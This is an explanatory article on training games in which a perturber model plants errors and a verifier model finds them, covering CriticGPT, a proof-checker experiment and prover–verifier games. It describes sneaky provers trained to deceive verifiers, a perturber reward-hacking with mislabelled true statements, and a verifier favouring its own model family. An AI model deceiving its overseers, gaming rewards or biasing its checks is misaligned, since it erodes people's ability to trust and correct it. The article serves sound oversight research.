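# Training games in which one model plants errors and another must find them

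## The oversight problem and the basic game

Some methods train AI systems to check work through a game between two players, usually both language models. The perturber puts an error into a text, a program or a chain of reasoning. The verifier reads the result and judges whether it contains an error and, in some versions, where the error is. Training rewards the verifier for judging correctly. In many versions it also rewards the perturber for errors the verifier misses, so as each player improves, the other's task gets harder. These methods are appealing because the correct answer is already known when an error is planted, so nobody has to hire an expert to mark the verifier's work.

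### Why flawed judgement produces flawed models

Language models learn much of their behaviour from judgements of their output. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those ratings, and training pushes the first model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. This depends on output being easier to judge than to produce. It usually is, as McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) note in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, but they expect models soon to reach a point where even experienced experts cannot reliably assess the output.

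Past that point, the feedback starts to do harm. The model is rewarded for whatever the judge approves, so it isn't penalized for errors the judge can't see. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that training on approval therefore concentrates the remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. The UK's AI Security Institute describes a worse case in its research agenda, *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, in which a reward model built on flawed judgements can train another model to deceive its supervisors.

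Scalable oversight is the search for methods of supervising AI work that is too hard or too plentiful for people to judge unaided. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) treated the problem mainly as one of quantity, because human feedback is expensive and training must therefore use little of it. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues emphasized difficulty in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). They wanted labels, rewards or critiques that stay reliable once models pass broadly human-level performance.

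The quantity of AI-written code is already a problem at the companies that build the models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, according to Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. They argue that the volume can overwhelm reviewers well before the work exceeds what experts can understand. They also know of no documented case of a leading lab using a scalable oversight protocol in production. So the games described here are research proposals, and the evidence for them comes from experiments.

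### The case for planting errors

One way to train a model to find mistakes in proofs is to collect flawed proofs and pay mathematicians to mark the flaws. This is slow and expensive, and it stops working once the proofs are too hard for the mathematicians. Another way is to take a proof known to be correct and insert a mistake. Whoever inserts the mistake knows which line changed, so no one else has to label it. In a blog post on training proof checkers this way, George explicitly makes the further assumption that adding mistakes is easier than detecting them.

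These are two separate claims, and neither is safe to take for granted.

Planting an error produces a correct label only if the edit really makes the text wrong, and often it doesn't. In *SPC* (Self-Play Critic), Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to corrupt single steps in mathematical solutions, then tested whether each corruption spoiled the rest of the solution. Between 21.5% and 33.6% of the edits did, depending on how much training the model had received. The test probably undercounts real errors, because a solver can recover from a bad step. Even so, labelling every edit "wrong" would mislabel many of them, so the labels need to be checked.

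Planting an error may be easier than finding one, because a perturber needs only one flaw anywhere in the text, while a verifier has to examine every line and recognise when nothing is wrong. But a crude error teaches a verifier very little. A useful error has to be both consequential and hard to notice, and writing one may take about as much understanding as catching it. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, both players began as copies of the same model, and the perturber started out weaker. Only 20.6% of its valid errors got past a verifier that had not yet been trained through play. After one round of play on each side, 13.2% did.

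George's result points the other way. The perturber was weaker at mathematics than the verifier, but training on its errors still moved the verifier's grades closer to those of professional mathematicians. Three other models trained on the same kind of data barely improved. The assumption is best treated as holding for some pairs of models and some kinds of error, so each experiment has to test it.

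There is also a gap between finding planted errors and finding natural ones, which a model or person makes while trying to be right. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, trained models to recognise and correct artificial errors inserted into their reasoning, and found no significant improvement in how the models handled their own errors. The models learned by imitating worked examples rather than by playing a game, so the result does not show whether training games would also fail, but it is a reason to check whether the final test in each experiment contained planted or natural errors.

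The planting game is easy to confuse with debate, another proposal for scalable oversight, but the two decide the winner differently. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two models argue before a human judge, who picks the winner. The method rests on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In the planting game, the record of the edit decides who won, so there are no advocates and no judge to persuade. This avoids a weakness measured in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), where rhetorical tricks shifted the verdicts of 369 people by 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them.

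### One round, on a four-line proof

Take the statement that the sum of two odd numbers is even, with this proof:

1. Let the two odd numbers be 2a+1 and 2b+1, where a and b are integers.
2. Their sum is 2a+1+2b+1.
3. 2a+1+2b+1 = 2(a+b+1).
4. This is twice an integer, so the sum is even.

The perturber receives the statement, the correct proof and an instruction to change one line to introduce an error that is hard to spot. It changes the third line to 2a+1+2b+1 = 2(a+b)+1, a natural slip that drops one of the two 1s.

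Before the altered proof is used, a validity check must confirm that the new line is false. Here a short program can do this by trying values of a and b. With a = b = 0, the left side is 2 and the right side is 1, so the line is false. If the perturber had written 2(b+a+1) instead, the two sides would be equal for every a and b, and the edit would fail the check.

The verifier then receives the statement and the four lines, without the original proof or any indication of whether this one has been altered. It writes out its reasoning and ends with a verdict, for instance "wrong, at line 3". It can reach that verdict by redoing the algebra, or by noticing that line 4 calls 2(a+b)+1 twice an integer even though it is odd, which takes no algebra. A better perturber would avoid leaving that second clue.

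In other rounds the verifier gets the proof unaltered, and the right verdict is "no error". With the payments that Chen and colleagues used, the possible outcomes are these:

| What happened | Perturber | Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Real error, verifier catches it | −1 | +1 |
| Real error, verifier misses it | +1 | −1 |
| Edit fails the validity check | −1 | not shown the text |
| Clean text, verifier accepts it | no part in the round | +1 |
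| Clean text, verifier calls it wrong | no part in the round | −1 |

### How the scores change the models

Reinforcement learning uses these scores as rewards for the models' outputs. It adjusts each model's internal numbers so that high-scoring outputs become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

A single reward carries little information, though. A score of +1 on a proof that the verifier always gets right is no reason to change anything. Many of these experiments therefore use a method called group relative policy optimisation, which has the model attempt the same task several times and compares each attempt with the others. Zou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Hide and Seek with LLMs*, use eight attempts per group. Each attempt gets an "advantage":

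advantage = (reward of this attempt − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

A tiny constant added to the divisor prevents division by zero. Training then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. It caps how far one update can change the model and usually penalizes drifting far from the starting model.

Suppose the verifier judges the altered proof eight times, catching the error six times and accepting the proof twice. The average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87. Each catch gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each miss about −1.73, so training discourages the reasoning behind each miss much more strongly than it encourages the reasoning behind each catch.

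The same arithmetic applies to the perturber. It writes eight edits of the proof, and the verifier judges each. If the verifier catches seven and misses one, the missed edit has an advantage of about +2.65 and the others about −0.38. The next version of the perturber will write more edits like the successful one. Zou and colleagues alternate the two updates. *Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) also does this, holding one player fixed while the other trains. When the players are copies of one model, or one model under two sets of instructions, this is self-play, in which each role supplies the other's training tasks.

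If all eight attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026) ran into this in *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* when they trained a model to recover from corrupted reasoning. Early in training it almost never recovered, so whole groups of attempts failed, and they had to add examples of successful repairs for the model to imitate. Errors that the verifier always catches or never catches are equally useless for training, so the game produces learning only while the two sides stay reasonably well matched.

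### Four choices that every version has to make

"Perturber" is a descriptive name, and the papers have no common term for the role. Chen and colleagues call it the "sneaky generator", Zou and colleagues "Sneaky", Yang and colleagues the "generator", and Li and colleagues the "polluter". Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) call it the "sneaky prover" in their work on prover–verifier games, where the model writes a whole deceptive solution. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) uses "bug-injection agent". The verifier is called the "critic", "detector" or "Diagnosis", and in some of these games it must fix the errors as well as find them.

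Versions of this game go by different names, but anyone designing one must decide what the model planting errors may change, how to confirm that a planted error is real, how to reward each model, and how many texts without errors to include.

The perturber may edit a single step, as in Chen and colleagues' game, a short stretch of reasoning (about a tenth of the whole in Li and colleagues' game), or an entire answer. More freedom allows more interesting errors. In the proof about odd numbers, a perturber allowed to rewrite every line could call both numbers 2a+1. Their sum is then 4a+2, which is even. The equations and the conclusion are all true, but the proof is wrong because it covers only the case where the two numbers are equal.

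That example also defeats the validity check from the worked round, since no choice of numbers exposes a false line. This makes confirmation the hardest of the four choices. It is easy for software, because running the code can show that a bug is present. Chen and colleagues had a model finish each solution several times from the original step and several times from the altered one, and kept the pair only if the original led to the right answer at least 75% of the time and the altered step never did. Yang and colleagues, who worked on claims about documents, had no such test. Their perturber could earn reward by writing true statements, which entered the data labelled false, until they added checks to block it. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the reward was meant to measure. The difficulty of confirmation is awkward for the whole approach, because people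 most need a trained verifier on tasks with no clear standard of correctness, where a validity check is also hardest to build.

The reward rule determines which errors the perturber learns to write. Under a zero-sum rule, where one side gains exactly what the other loses, the perturber does best by writing errors that the verifier never finds, even though the verifier learns nothing from them. A learnability reward is instead highest for errors that the verifier catches only occasionally.

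The game includes clean texts because otherwise a verifier could get full marks by answering "wrong" every time. Some models lean toward that answer even without this training: in Chen and colleagues' tests on one set of human-marked solutions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, correctly labelled 85.2% of the wrong steps but only 18.6% of the correct ones. Chen and colleagues gave their own verifier equal numbers of correct and wrong steps in its initial training and kept mixing in correct steps during the game.

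An even mix also has a drawback, because real work seldom contains errors half the time. Suppose a verifier catches 90% of wrong texts and raises a false alarm on 10% of correct ones. When half the texts are wrong, nine out of ten of its alarms are justified. When one text in a hundred is wrong, only about one alarm in twelve is justified, so a person has to sort through about eleven false alarms for each wrong text the verifier catches.

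## Errors planted by people or by a fixed model: CriticGPT and a proof-checking experiment

The simplest version of the game trains only the verifier. People or a fixed model plant the errors, so the designer doesn't need a reward rule for the perturber or a way to keep the two players evenly matched. OpenAI tried this with human perturbers in its 2024 CriticGPT project. Charlie George later tried it on mathematical proofs, with a model planting the errors.

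### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

CriticGPT is a version of GPT-4 that reads a programming question and a model-written answer, then writes a critique that quotes passages of the code and comments on what is wrong with each. OpenAI built CriticGPT to help the contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers for reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Those contractors also planted the errors. They edited code written by ChatGPT to introduce subtle bugs, then described each bug as if they had caught it in code review. One example in McAleese and colleagues' paper is a Python function that should return n separate empty lists. The altered version returns `[[]] * n`, which looks equivalent but refers to a single list n times, so adding an item to one of the lists adds it to all of them.

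The bugs also had to be hard to find, so contractors ran an existing critic model on the altered code three times, and the critic was supposed to miss the bug at least once. OpenAI didn't strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler. The team updated the critic twice during the project, so some bugs were tested against ChatGPT and others against an early CriticGPT. The test measured only how hard a bug was to find, and OpenAI relied mainly on the contractor's judgement about whether an edit really broke the program.

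CriticGPT's reward was based on human judgments of critiques, not on an automatic score for each bug caught or missed. The contractor who had planted a bug compared four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one made from the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor scored each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it caught the planted bug, whether it invented problems, and how good it was overall. OpenAI then trained a reward model on the overall rankings and used it to train CriticGPT with standard reinforcement learning.

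The planted bug gave human judges something definite to look for. Two contractors comparing the same critiques agreed more often when they had a description of a specific bug. The paper's most direct evidence that planting errors helped is that a critic trained only on unaltered code did much worse on both planted and natural bugs, although GPT-4 rather than people judged that comparison.

Edits can also leave traces unrelated to the bug, such as a change in style. McAleese and colleagues checked for these by training classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small models did poorly and accuracy rose smoothly with model size, which suggests that the edits left no trivial clue.

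A last step takes place when CriticGPT is in use. It generates 28 candidate critiques and picks the one with the highest value of

reward-model score + length bonus × number of quoted passages

A larger bonus produces longer critiques, which catch more bugs and also make more false claims. The standard setting gave four comments on average.

### What CriticGPT caught and what it invented

Contractors preferred model-written critiques to those of other contractors more than 80% of the time on planted bugs. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of these bugs than the contractors did, even though the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on a typical critique. McAleese and colleagues estimate from a rough extrapolation that ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much pre-training compute to match CriticGPT's catch rate.

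The natural bugs came from ChatGPT answers that an earlier rater had marked down and found a clear fault in. On these bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 62.8% of the time, and to ChatGPT's 62.7% of the time. The smaller lead over people is partly because people found these bugs easier to spot than the planted ones.

Training on planted bugs also taught the critic to leave out many types of error that contractors seldom planted. Without the search step, it could be less thorough than ChatGPT on natural bugs. However, it was still more thorough and more accurate on those bugs than a version of ChatGPT trained with similar resources, so some of the skill did transfer.

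People had already caught every natural bug in this test, so it can't show whether the critic finds bugs that people miss. Another experiment tests this more directly. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on a large set of ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with access to the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, and reading a critique may lead a reviewer to give a lower rating. Even so, the experiment found hundreds of errors that had passed human review.

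CriticGPT also invented bugs. Its critiques contained false or petty complaints much more often than human critiques did, though less often than ChatGPT's. In one sample, it reviewed a function meant to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir". It correctly objected that the function checked only how the file's path began, so a file in a folder with a similar name would also pass. But it also exaggerated minor points, such as the code opening the file in read-only mode.

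McAleese and colleagues found that models that invented more bugs also tended to catch more real ones, which makes a catch rate hard to interpret alone. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) found the same trade-off in newer models. One model reviewed Python functions written by another. All the functions passed the tests the reviewer could see, but some failed hidden tests. A single reading flagged 10.7% of the faulty functions. When a flag from any of eight readings counted, the reviewer caught 30.0% of the faulty functions but also flagged 16.0% of the correct ones. CriticGPT's main tests used only code with a known bug, so they do not measure how often it flags correct code.

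People working with CriticGPT received its critique as a draft to edit. They often kept or deleted comments and less often added their own. On natural bugs, other contractors preferred the resulting critiques to those of unassisted people 60.4% of the time, no better than the 62.8% for CriticGPT alone. But teams of people and CriticGPT invented fewer bugs than CriticGPT alone and were about as thorough. They still invented more bugs than unassisted people did, and OpenAI acknowledges in *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) that trainers sometimes mislabel answers after seeing an invented bug.

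The critic did not help with harder problems, which is discouraging for scalable oversight. McAleese and colleagues gave contractors two solutions to a difficult programming-contest problem, one correct and one not, and 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running any code. Critiques made no significant difference to their accuracy. The team suspects this is because ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce a correct solution, while the critic got only one attempt at each critique.

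OpenAI did not end up relying on CriticGPT. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write that it was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for practical deployment. The code reviewer they describe can search a whole codebase and run programs. They tuned it to avoid false alarms, even though this meant missing some bugs, because developers stop using a tool that raises too many. By October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 external code changes a day. Trębacz and colleagues do not say whether they used planted bugs to train it.

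### A proof checker trained on GPT-4.1's mistakes

McAleese and colleagues suggested training models to plant the bugs, partly because contractors' bugs differed from the ones models make naturally. In George's experiment, a model planted the errors, but it did not learn from the results.

George started with 2,000 proofs from ProofWiki, an online collection of mathematical proofs, and had GPT-4.1 insert subtle mistakes while keeping the text superficially plausible. GPT-4.1 also rated the difficulty of each proof from 1 to 5. George trained only on proofs rated 2, which had looked most useful in early experiments. The verifiers were o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, and three models with openly available weights: Qwen 3 8B, Qwen 3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each verifier was given a proof and output its confidence that the proof was correct, from 0 to 100.

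The target is 100 for a correct proof and 0 for one with a planted error. For a properly formatted answer, the reward is

reward = 1 − |stated confidence − target| ÷ 100

and a badly formatted answer earns −0.2. Suppose the verifier reads an altered proof and states a confidence of 30. The error is 30 points, so the reward is 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. If the proof had been correct, the same answer would have earned 1 − 0.70 = 0.30.

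George wanted calibrated confidence, meaning that proofs given 70% should turn out to be correct about 70% of the time. This reward doesn't encourage that. Take a verifier that believes, accurately, that a proof has a 70% chance of being correct. If it states a confidence q, written as a fraction, it earns q when the proof is correct and 1 − q when it isn't. Its expected reward is

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

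which keeps rising until q reaches 1. The verifier does best by claiming certainty. If it thought the proof more likely wrong than right, it would do best by stating 0.

Squaring the error fixes the problem. A scoring rule is "proper" if honest confidence gets the best expected score, and *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) lists the squared-error rule, known as the Brier score, among the standard examples. Here is what the same verifier can expect under each rule:

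| Stated confidence | Expected reward, absolute error | Expected reward, squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 70% (honest) | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 |

George based the reward on *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025), but that paper used a logarithmic rule, which is proper. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) objects to a similar absolute-difference reward on the same grounds. The flaw matters more as training continues, because a verifier that fully optimised George's reward would give almost every proof 0 or 100. It could still separate good proofs from bad ones, but its confidence would no longer show which verdicts needed rechecking.

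### Transfer to olympiad solutions

George tested the verifiers on natural errors in leading models' solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) and International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Mathematicians had already graded these solutions. Each competition has six problems worth seven points each, for a total of 42. George converted the verifiers' confidence to points proportionally, so 70% became 4.9 out of 7.

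On USAMO, the trained o4-mini's total differed from the human total by 5.91 points on average. This gap was 46% smaller than the untrained model's, which implies that the untrained model was off by about 11 points. The trained model was also closer to the human graders than o3, a stronger OpenAI model. On IMO, training helped again, but o3 did better than the trained o4-mini.

The open models learned to spot GPT-4.1's errors, yet their grading of olympiad solutions hardly changed:

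| Verifier | Gain in reward on planted errors | Improvement in USAMO grading |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 13% | 46% |
| Qwen 3 30B | 17.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 23% | minor |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.2% | minor |

Qwen 3 8B gained most on the planted errors and almost nothing on the natural ones, so improvement on planted errors is a poor guide to improvement on natural ones. The comparison can't show why o4-mini was different, because the models were trained differently. George trained o4-mini through OpenAI's service, whose default settings worked well, whereas the open models had only 55 training steps each and took about 15 attempts to get good results even on planted errors.

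Open models can learn to check proofs when they are trained on expert marks. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a verifier built on the 35-billion-parameter Intern-S2-Preview and rewarded for agreeing with expert assessments. The full system accepts a proof only if it passes all eight separate readings. Its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are justified, was 82.1 out of 100, well ahead of GPT-5.5's. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), experts scored model-written proofs, and their scores served as the verifier's training targets. None of these experiments compared the two methods directly by training the same model once on planted errors and once on expert marks.

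o4-mini may have improved simply by becoming stricter. If the untrained model was too generous, lowering every mark would have brought it closer to the human graders without making it better at telling good solutions from bad ones. George doubts this explanation, because only o4-mini showed strong transfer.

A further experiment gives a better reason for doubt. George had a model write four solutions to each problem and kept the one the verifier was most confident in. When the trained o4-mini chose, Gemini 2.5 Pro's USAMO score rose by 46% and o3's by 32%. When the untrained o4-mini or GPT-4.1 chose, scores fell. Lowering every mark equally would not change which solution comes first, so the training does seem to have improved o4-mini's ability to rank solutions.

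The trained verifier generally graded stronger models' solutions less accurately, probably because their errors were less obvious. It also seemed to overrate solutions from its own family, OpenAI's o-series, and its own solutions most of all. George speculates that it recognises and trusts its own style. This bias is a serious weakness in an overseer, since a company might well use one of its models to check another.

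### How far to trust the result

All of this comes from one author's blog post, and the two competitions have only 12 problems in total. With so few problems, a small gain can look large as a percentage. If a model had scored 15 of the 42 points, a 46% improvement would be about seven points, the value of a single problem. George calls the evidence very early, and the experiment needs to be repeated with several training runs and many more problems.

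George reports no validity check on the planted errors. If GPT-4.1 sometimes rewrote a line without making it false, the verifier lost reward for correctly accepting the proof. *FormalRx* (2026) did filter its planted errors. It had Claude Sonnet 4 alter formal mathematical statements so that the statements no longer matched their plain-English versions. Of about 70,000 attempts, 56,000 still compiled, and 52,521 of those passed a second model's check that the error was real and of the intended type, so about a quarter of the attempts never reached the training data. The second model can also make mistakes, but a similar check would have given some idea of how many of George's labels were wrong.

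The post also describes no test of whether a verifier could spot the altered proofs without finding the errors. People wrote the clean proofs, while the altered ones had passed through GPT-4.1, so a verifier could earn reward by recognising the model's style. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) describes simple precautions for errors planted in models' reasoning, such as rejecting altered texts whose length has changed by more than 15% or that contain phrases like "I made a mistake". When Gemini 2.5 Pro planted errors in answers to graduate-level science questions, only 54.6% of the altered texts met the length limit. Learning to recognise style can't easily explain by itself why o4-mini got better at choosing among four solutions all written by one model, but it might explain why the open models improved on planted errors and hardly at all on natural ones.

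### Why a weak perturber can help and a fixed one can run out

A model can learn from errors planted by GPT-4.1 even if it is better at mathematics than GPT-4.1, as o4-mini and both Qwen models were. Much of the expertise in the training data came from the people who wrote the proofs, and GPT-4.1 only had to damage their work. Similarly, the CriticGPT contractors were much worse than ChatGPT at finding planted bugs, but the bugs they planted helped to train a better critic than ChatGPT.

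George suggests that o4-mini could already check its own work, using habits such as backtracking learned in earlier training, and needed only a little practice to start applying them when grading someone else's. If so, the planted errors don't need to be as deep as the ones the verifier will later face, because their purpose is to reward careful checking. This would also explain why the open models gained so little, if they had less of this ability to begin with. The explanation is plausible but untested, since George could not see o4-mini's reasoning.

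If it is right, a weak perturber can prompt a verifier to use skills it already has, but is less likely to teach the verifier to recognise mistakes that the perturber doesn't understand. Even for simple errors, practice may not transfer. Wu and colleagues found that practice on planted errors did not carry over to a model's own errors.

A fixed perturber also keeps making the same kinds of mistake however good the verifier becomes. Once the verifier grades every proof correctly, all its attempts earn the same reward and it stops learning. More proofs won't help much if they contain the same kinds of error. If some labels are wrong, further training can make the verifier worse, because it now loses reward mainly for correctly accepting harmless edits that were labelled as errors.

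OpenAI dealt with this by updating the critic that contractors had to beat, which pushed them to plant bugs that were harder to find. This worked because people could adapt, but OpenAI had to go back to them for new bugs each time the critic improved. Games such as Chen and colleagues' Self-Play Critic instead train the perturber along with the verifier, so the errors can change without more human work.

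## Prover–verifier games: whole solutions written to deceive

In a prover–verifier game, the model that produces the errors learns alongside the verifier, and it writes a whole deceptive argument instead of altering a correct one. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proposed the game as a way for a weak but trusted model to get reliable answers from a stronger model that may be deceptive. In 2024, researchers at OpenAI applied it to language models, mainly to make correct solutions easier to check.

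### Why the verifier should commit first

The original game uses yes-or-no questions. The prover sees the question and sends the verifier one message. The verifier earns reward for answering correctly, while the prover earns reward whenever the verifier says "yes", whether or not that is correct. So the prover helps the verifier when the correct answer is yes and tries to deceive it when the correct answer is no.

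In one experiment, each image was a 10-by-10 grid of red and blue squares containing a single plus sign, and the verifier had to determine whether the plus was blue. It could examine only part of the image, so it relied on the prover for the position to check. If the plus was blue, the prover sent its position. Otherwise, the prover sent the position of the patch that looked most like a blue plus, and a good verifier checked there and answered "no".

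Anil and colleagues want the verifier to be complete and sound. It is complete if some prover can always convince it of a correct "yes", and sound if no prover can ever convince it of an incorrect one. Because soundness has to hold against every possible prover, trying out a few attacks can't establish it.

Whether the game produces such a verifier depends on which player settles on a strategy first. Suppose the prover goes first and the verifier adapts. The prover's loss on each question is −log(p), where p is the probability the verifier gives to "yes". Half the questions have the answer "yes", and the verifier can't solve any of them alone. If the prover sends a valid proof whenever one exists, the verifier learns to give "yes" a probability of 99% when it sees a proof and 1% when it doesn't. The prover's average loss is then about 2.3. If the prover sends the same empty message every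 time, the verifier can't do better than giving "yes" a probability of 50%, and the prover's average loss is only 0.69. The prover therefore does best by sending no information, a failure that Anil and colleagues call "flood-the-zone".

When the verifier commits first, the prover will exploit any gap in its checking rule, so the verifier's best choice is a rule that is both complete and sound, if one is available to it. Anil and colleagues proved that the equilibria of this version are exactly the outcomes with both properties. The proof requires the verifier to commit before it sees the question, since otherwise it could commit to the right answer and ignore the prover. If both players choose at once, a complete and sound rule is still stable, but so is an outcome in which the verifier ignores the prover and the prover gains nothing by sending anything useful.

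Requiring that the verifier never be fooled also limits which problems the game can cover. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) explains that any problem with such a protocol must belong to the class NP, meaning that every "yes" has a reasonably short proof that a computer can check quickly. Computer scientists generally think that tolerating a small chance of error is what lets interactive proofs cover problems outside NP.

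Anil and colleagues tested the game on two toy problems. They didn't trust the verifier's accuracy during training, because the verifier might have learned to recognise some incidental feature of the prover's messages when it was lying. So they froze the verifier, then either kept training the prover against it or searched directly for messages that would fool it. On the image task, the verifier still accepted the true claims and rejected essentially all the false ones from the further-trained prover. Against the direct search, it scored 0.99 out of 1. A verifier trained with a prover that always cooperated accepted every false claim.

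### A large prover and a small verifier

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) moved the game to grade-school mathematics problems with known numerical answers. Both models came from the GPT-4 family, and in the main experiment the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pre-training compute. The small verifier stood in for a person checking a much more capable model.

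One prover plays two roles, set by its instructions. In the helpful role, it should solve the problem and explain every step. In the sneaky (perturber) role, it should "introduce a subtle flaw that changes the solution" without pointing it out, supposedly to make a study aid.

The validity check is a program that compares the final answer with the known one. A wrong answer guarantees that the solution contains an error, so nobody has to test whether an edit introduced one. But the program doesn't locate the error, and it counts a solution as correct if bad reasoning happens to reach the right answer.

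The verifier reads a problem and a solution and gives the solution a score, V. It learns from pairs of solutions to the same problem, one correct and one wrong, by minimising

loss = −log σ(V(correct) − V(wrong))

plus a small penalty that keeps the scores centred on zero. The function σ turns the gap between the scores into a probability, so a lead of 2 points for the correct solution counts as 88% confidence that it is the better one.

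The prover writes a batch of solutions to one problem in one role. Let V′ be a solution's score minus the average score of its batch. When V′ is above zero, the rewards are

helpful reward = V′ if the answer is correct, −V′ if it is wrong

sneaky reward = V′ if the answer is wrong, −V′ if it is correct

and in either role a solution with V′ at or below zero earns −1.

Suppose the sneaky prover writes four solutions. A wrong one scores 2, a correct one scores 1, and two more wrong ones score 0 and −1. The average is 0.5, so the rewards are +1.5, −0.5, −1 and −1. The correct solution breaks the prover's instructions but still earns more than the two unconvincing wrong ones. This departs from the theory, in which every solution that fits the role should earn more than every solution that doesn't. Kirchner and colleagues put convincingness first because training worked better that way.

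Each round has the same order:

1. The verifier trains on a mixture of solutions from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds, half of them correct and half wrong. In the initial round all of them come from the original prover, so the errors are natural ones.
2. The verifier stays fixed while the prover trains against it in both roles. In the main experiment, this phase ends when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as highly as the helpful prover's correct ones.
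3. Some of the new prover's solutions replace older ones in the verifier's training mixture, and both models return to their starting weights.

Only the data mixture carries over from one round to the next, so the round-four verifier is the same small model as the round-three verifier, trained from scratch on a wider range of deceptions. Any difference between them comes from the data. Old tricks stay in the mixture, so the next sneaky prover has to find new ones. The prover and verifier also train on separate halves of the problems.

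The verifier moves first in every round, in keeping with the theory, but the theorem doesn't guarantee success here. Kirchner and colleagues proved their own version for provers that can produce any solution, and training two neural networks in turn may not reach the equilibrium.

### What changed over the rounds

To measure robustness, Kirchner and colleagues trained new provers only to deceive, using three reward rules, and counted the training steps each needed to beat the verifier. The count generally rose from round to round. After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute. A verifier with a thousandth of the compute remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until round four. These results show that the verifier became harder to fool, which is weaker than soundness.

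The game worked only when the verifier was neither too small nor too large. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated into repetitive filler. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust over the rounds, perhaps because the prover could more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out that badly chosen training settings caused either failure.

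They also tested the verifiers on natural errors. Each verifier scored a set of solutions written by the helpful prover, half correct and half wrong, and chose the one it scored highest. Later verifiers chose a correct solution more often. However, each verifier judged solutions from its own round's prover, so some of the improvement may have come from the solutions becoming easier to check.

In the main human test in OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), 75 contractors judged nearly 16,000 solutions, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. They made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from a prover trained only to get the right answer as on less optimised ones. With the helpful prover, their accuracy and speed improved over the rounds. By the end, they judged its solutions about as accurately as the starting model's,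 even though the prover solved many more problems.

This is the most useful result of the experiment, since nobody trained the prover on human judgements of clarity. The test is still narrow, because children's word problems are easy for adults and the time limit was what made them hard. A person who lacks time is in a different position from one who lacks the expertise to follow an argument at any speed.

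The evidence about deceptive solutions is weaker than the abstract of Kirchner and colleagues' paper suggests. It reports that people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as training went on. That finding comes from an earlier pilot with ten contractors, who had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over about a month. Kirchner and colleagues warn that practice or fatigue may have affected the results. Fatigue could explain the decline, but practice can't, because it should have made the contractors better.

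The solutions themselves did become subtler. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In round one, the sneaky prover correctly worked out that Shawna was 9, then wrote that 5 × 9 = 36. In round three, it multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. All the arithmetic in the round-three version is right, so a reader has to go back to the problem to find the mistake. GPT-4's ratings of short passages fit this pattern. The worst passage in each wrong solution stayed very poor while the average rating rose, so the flaws were taking up less of the text.

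Kirchner and colleagues suggest that such a prover could supply errors for training critics like CriticGPT. They did not train one this way.

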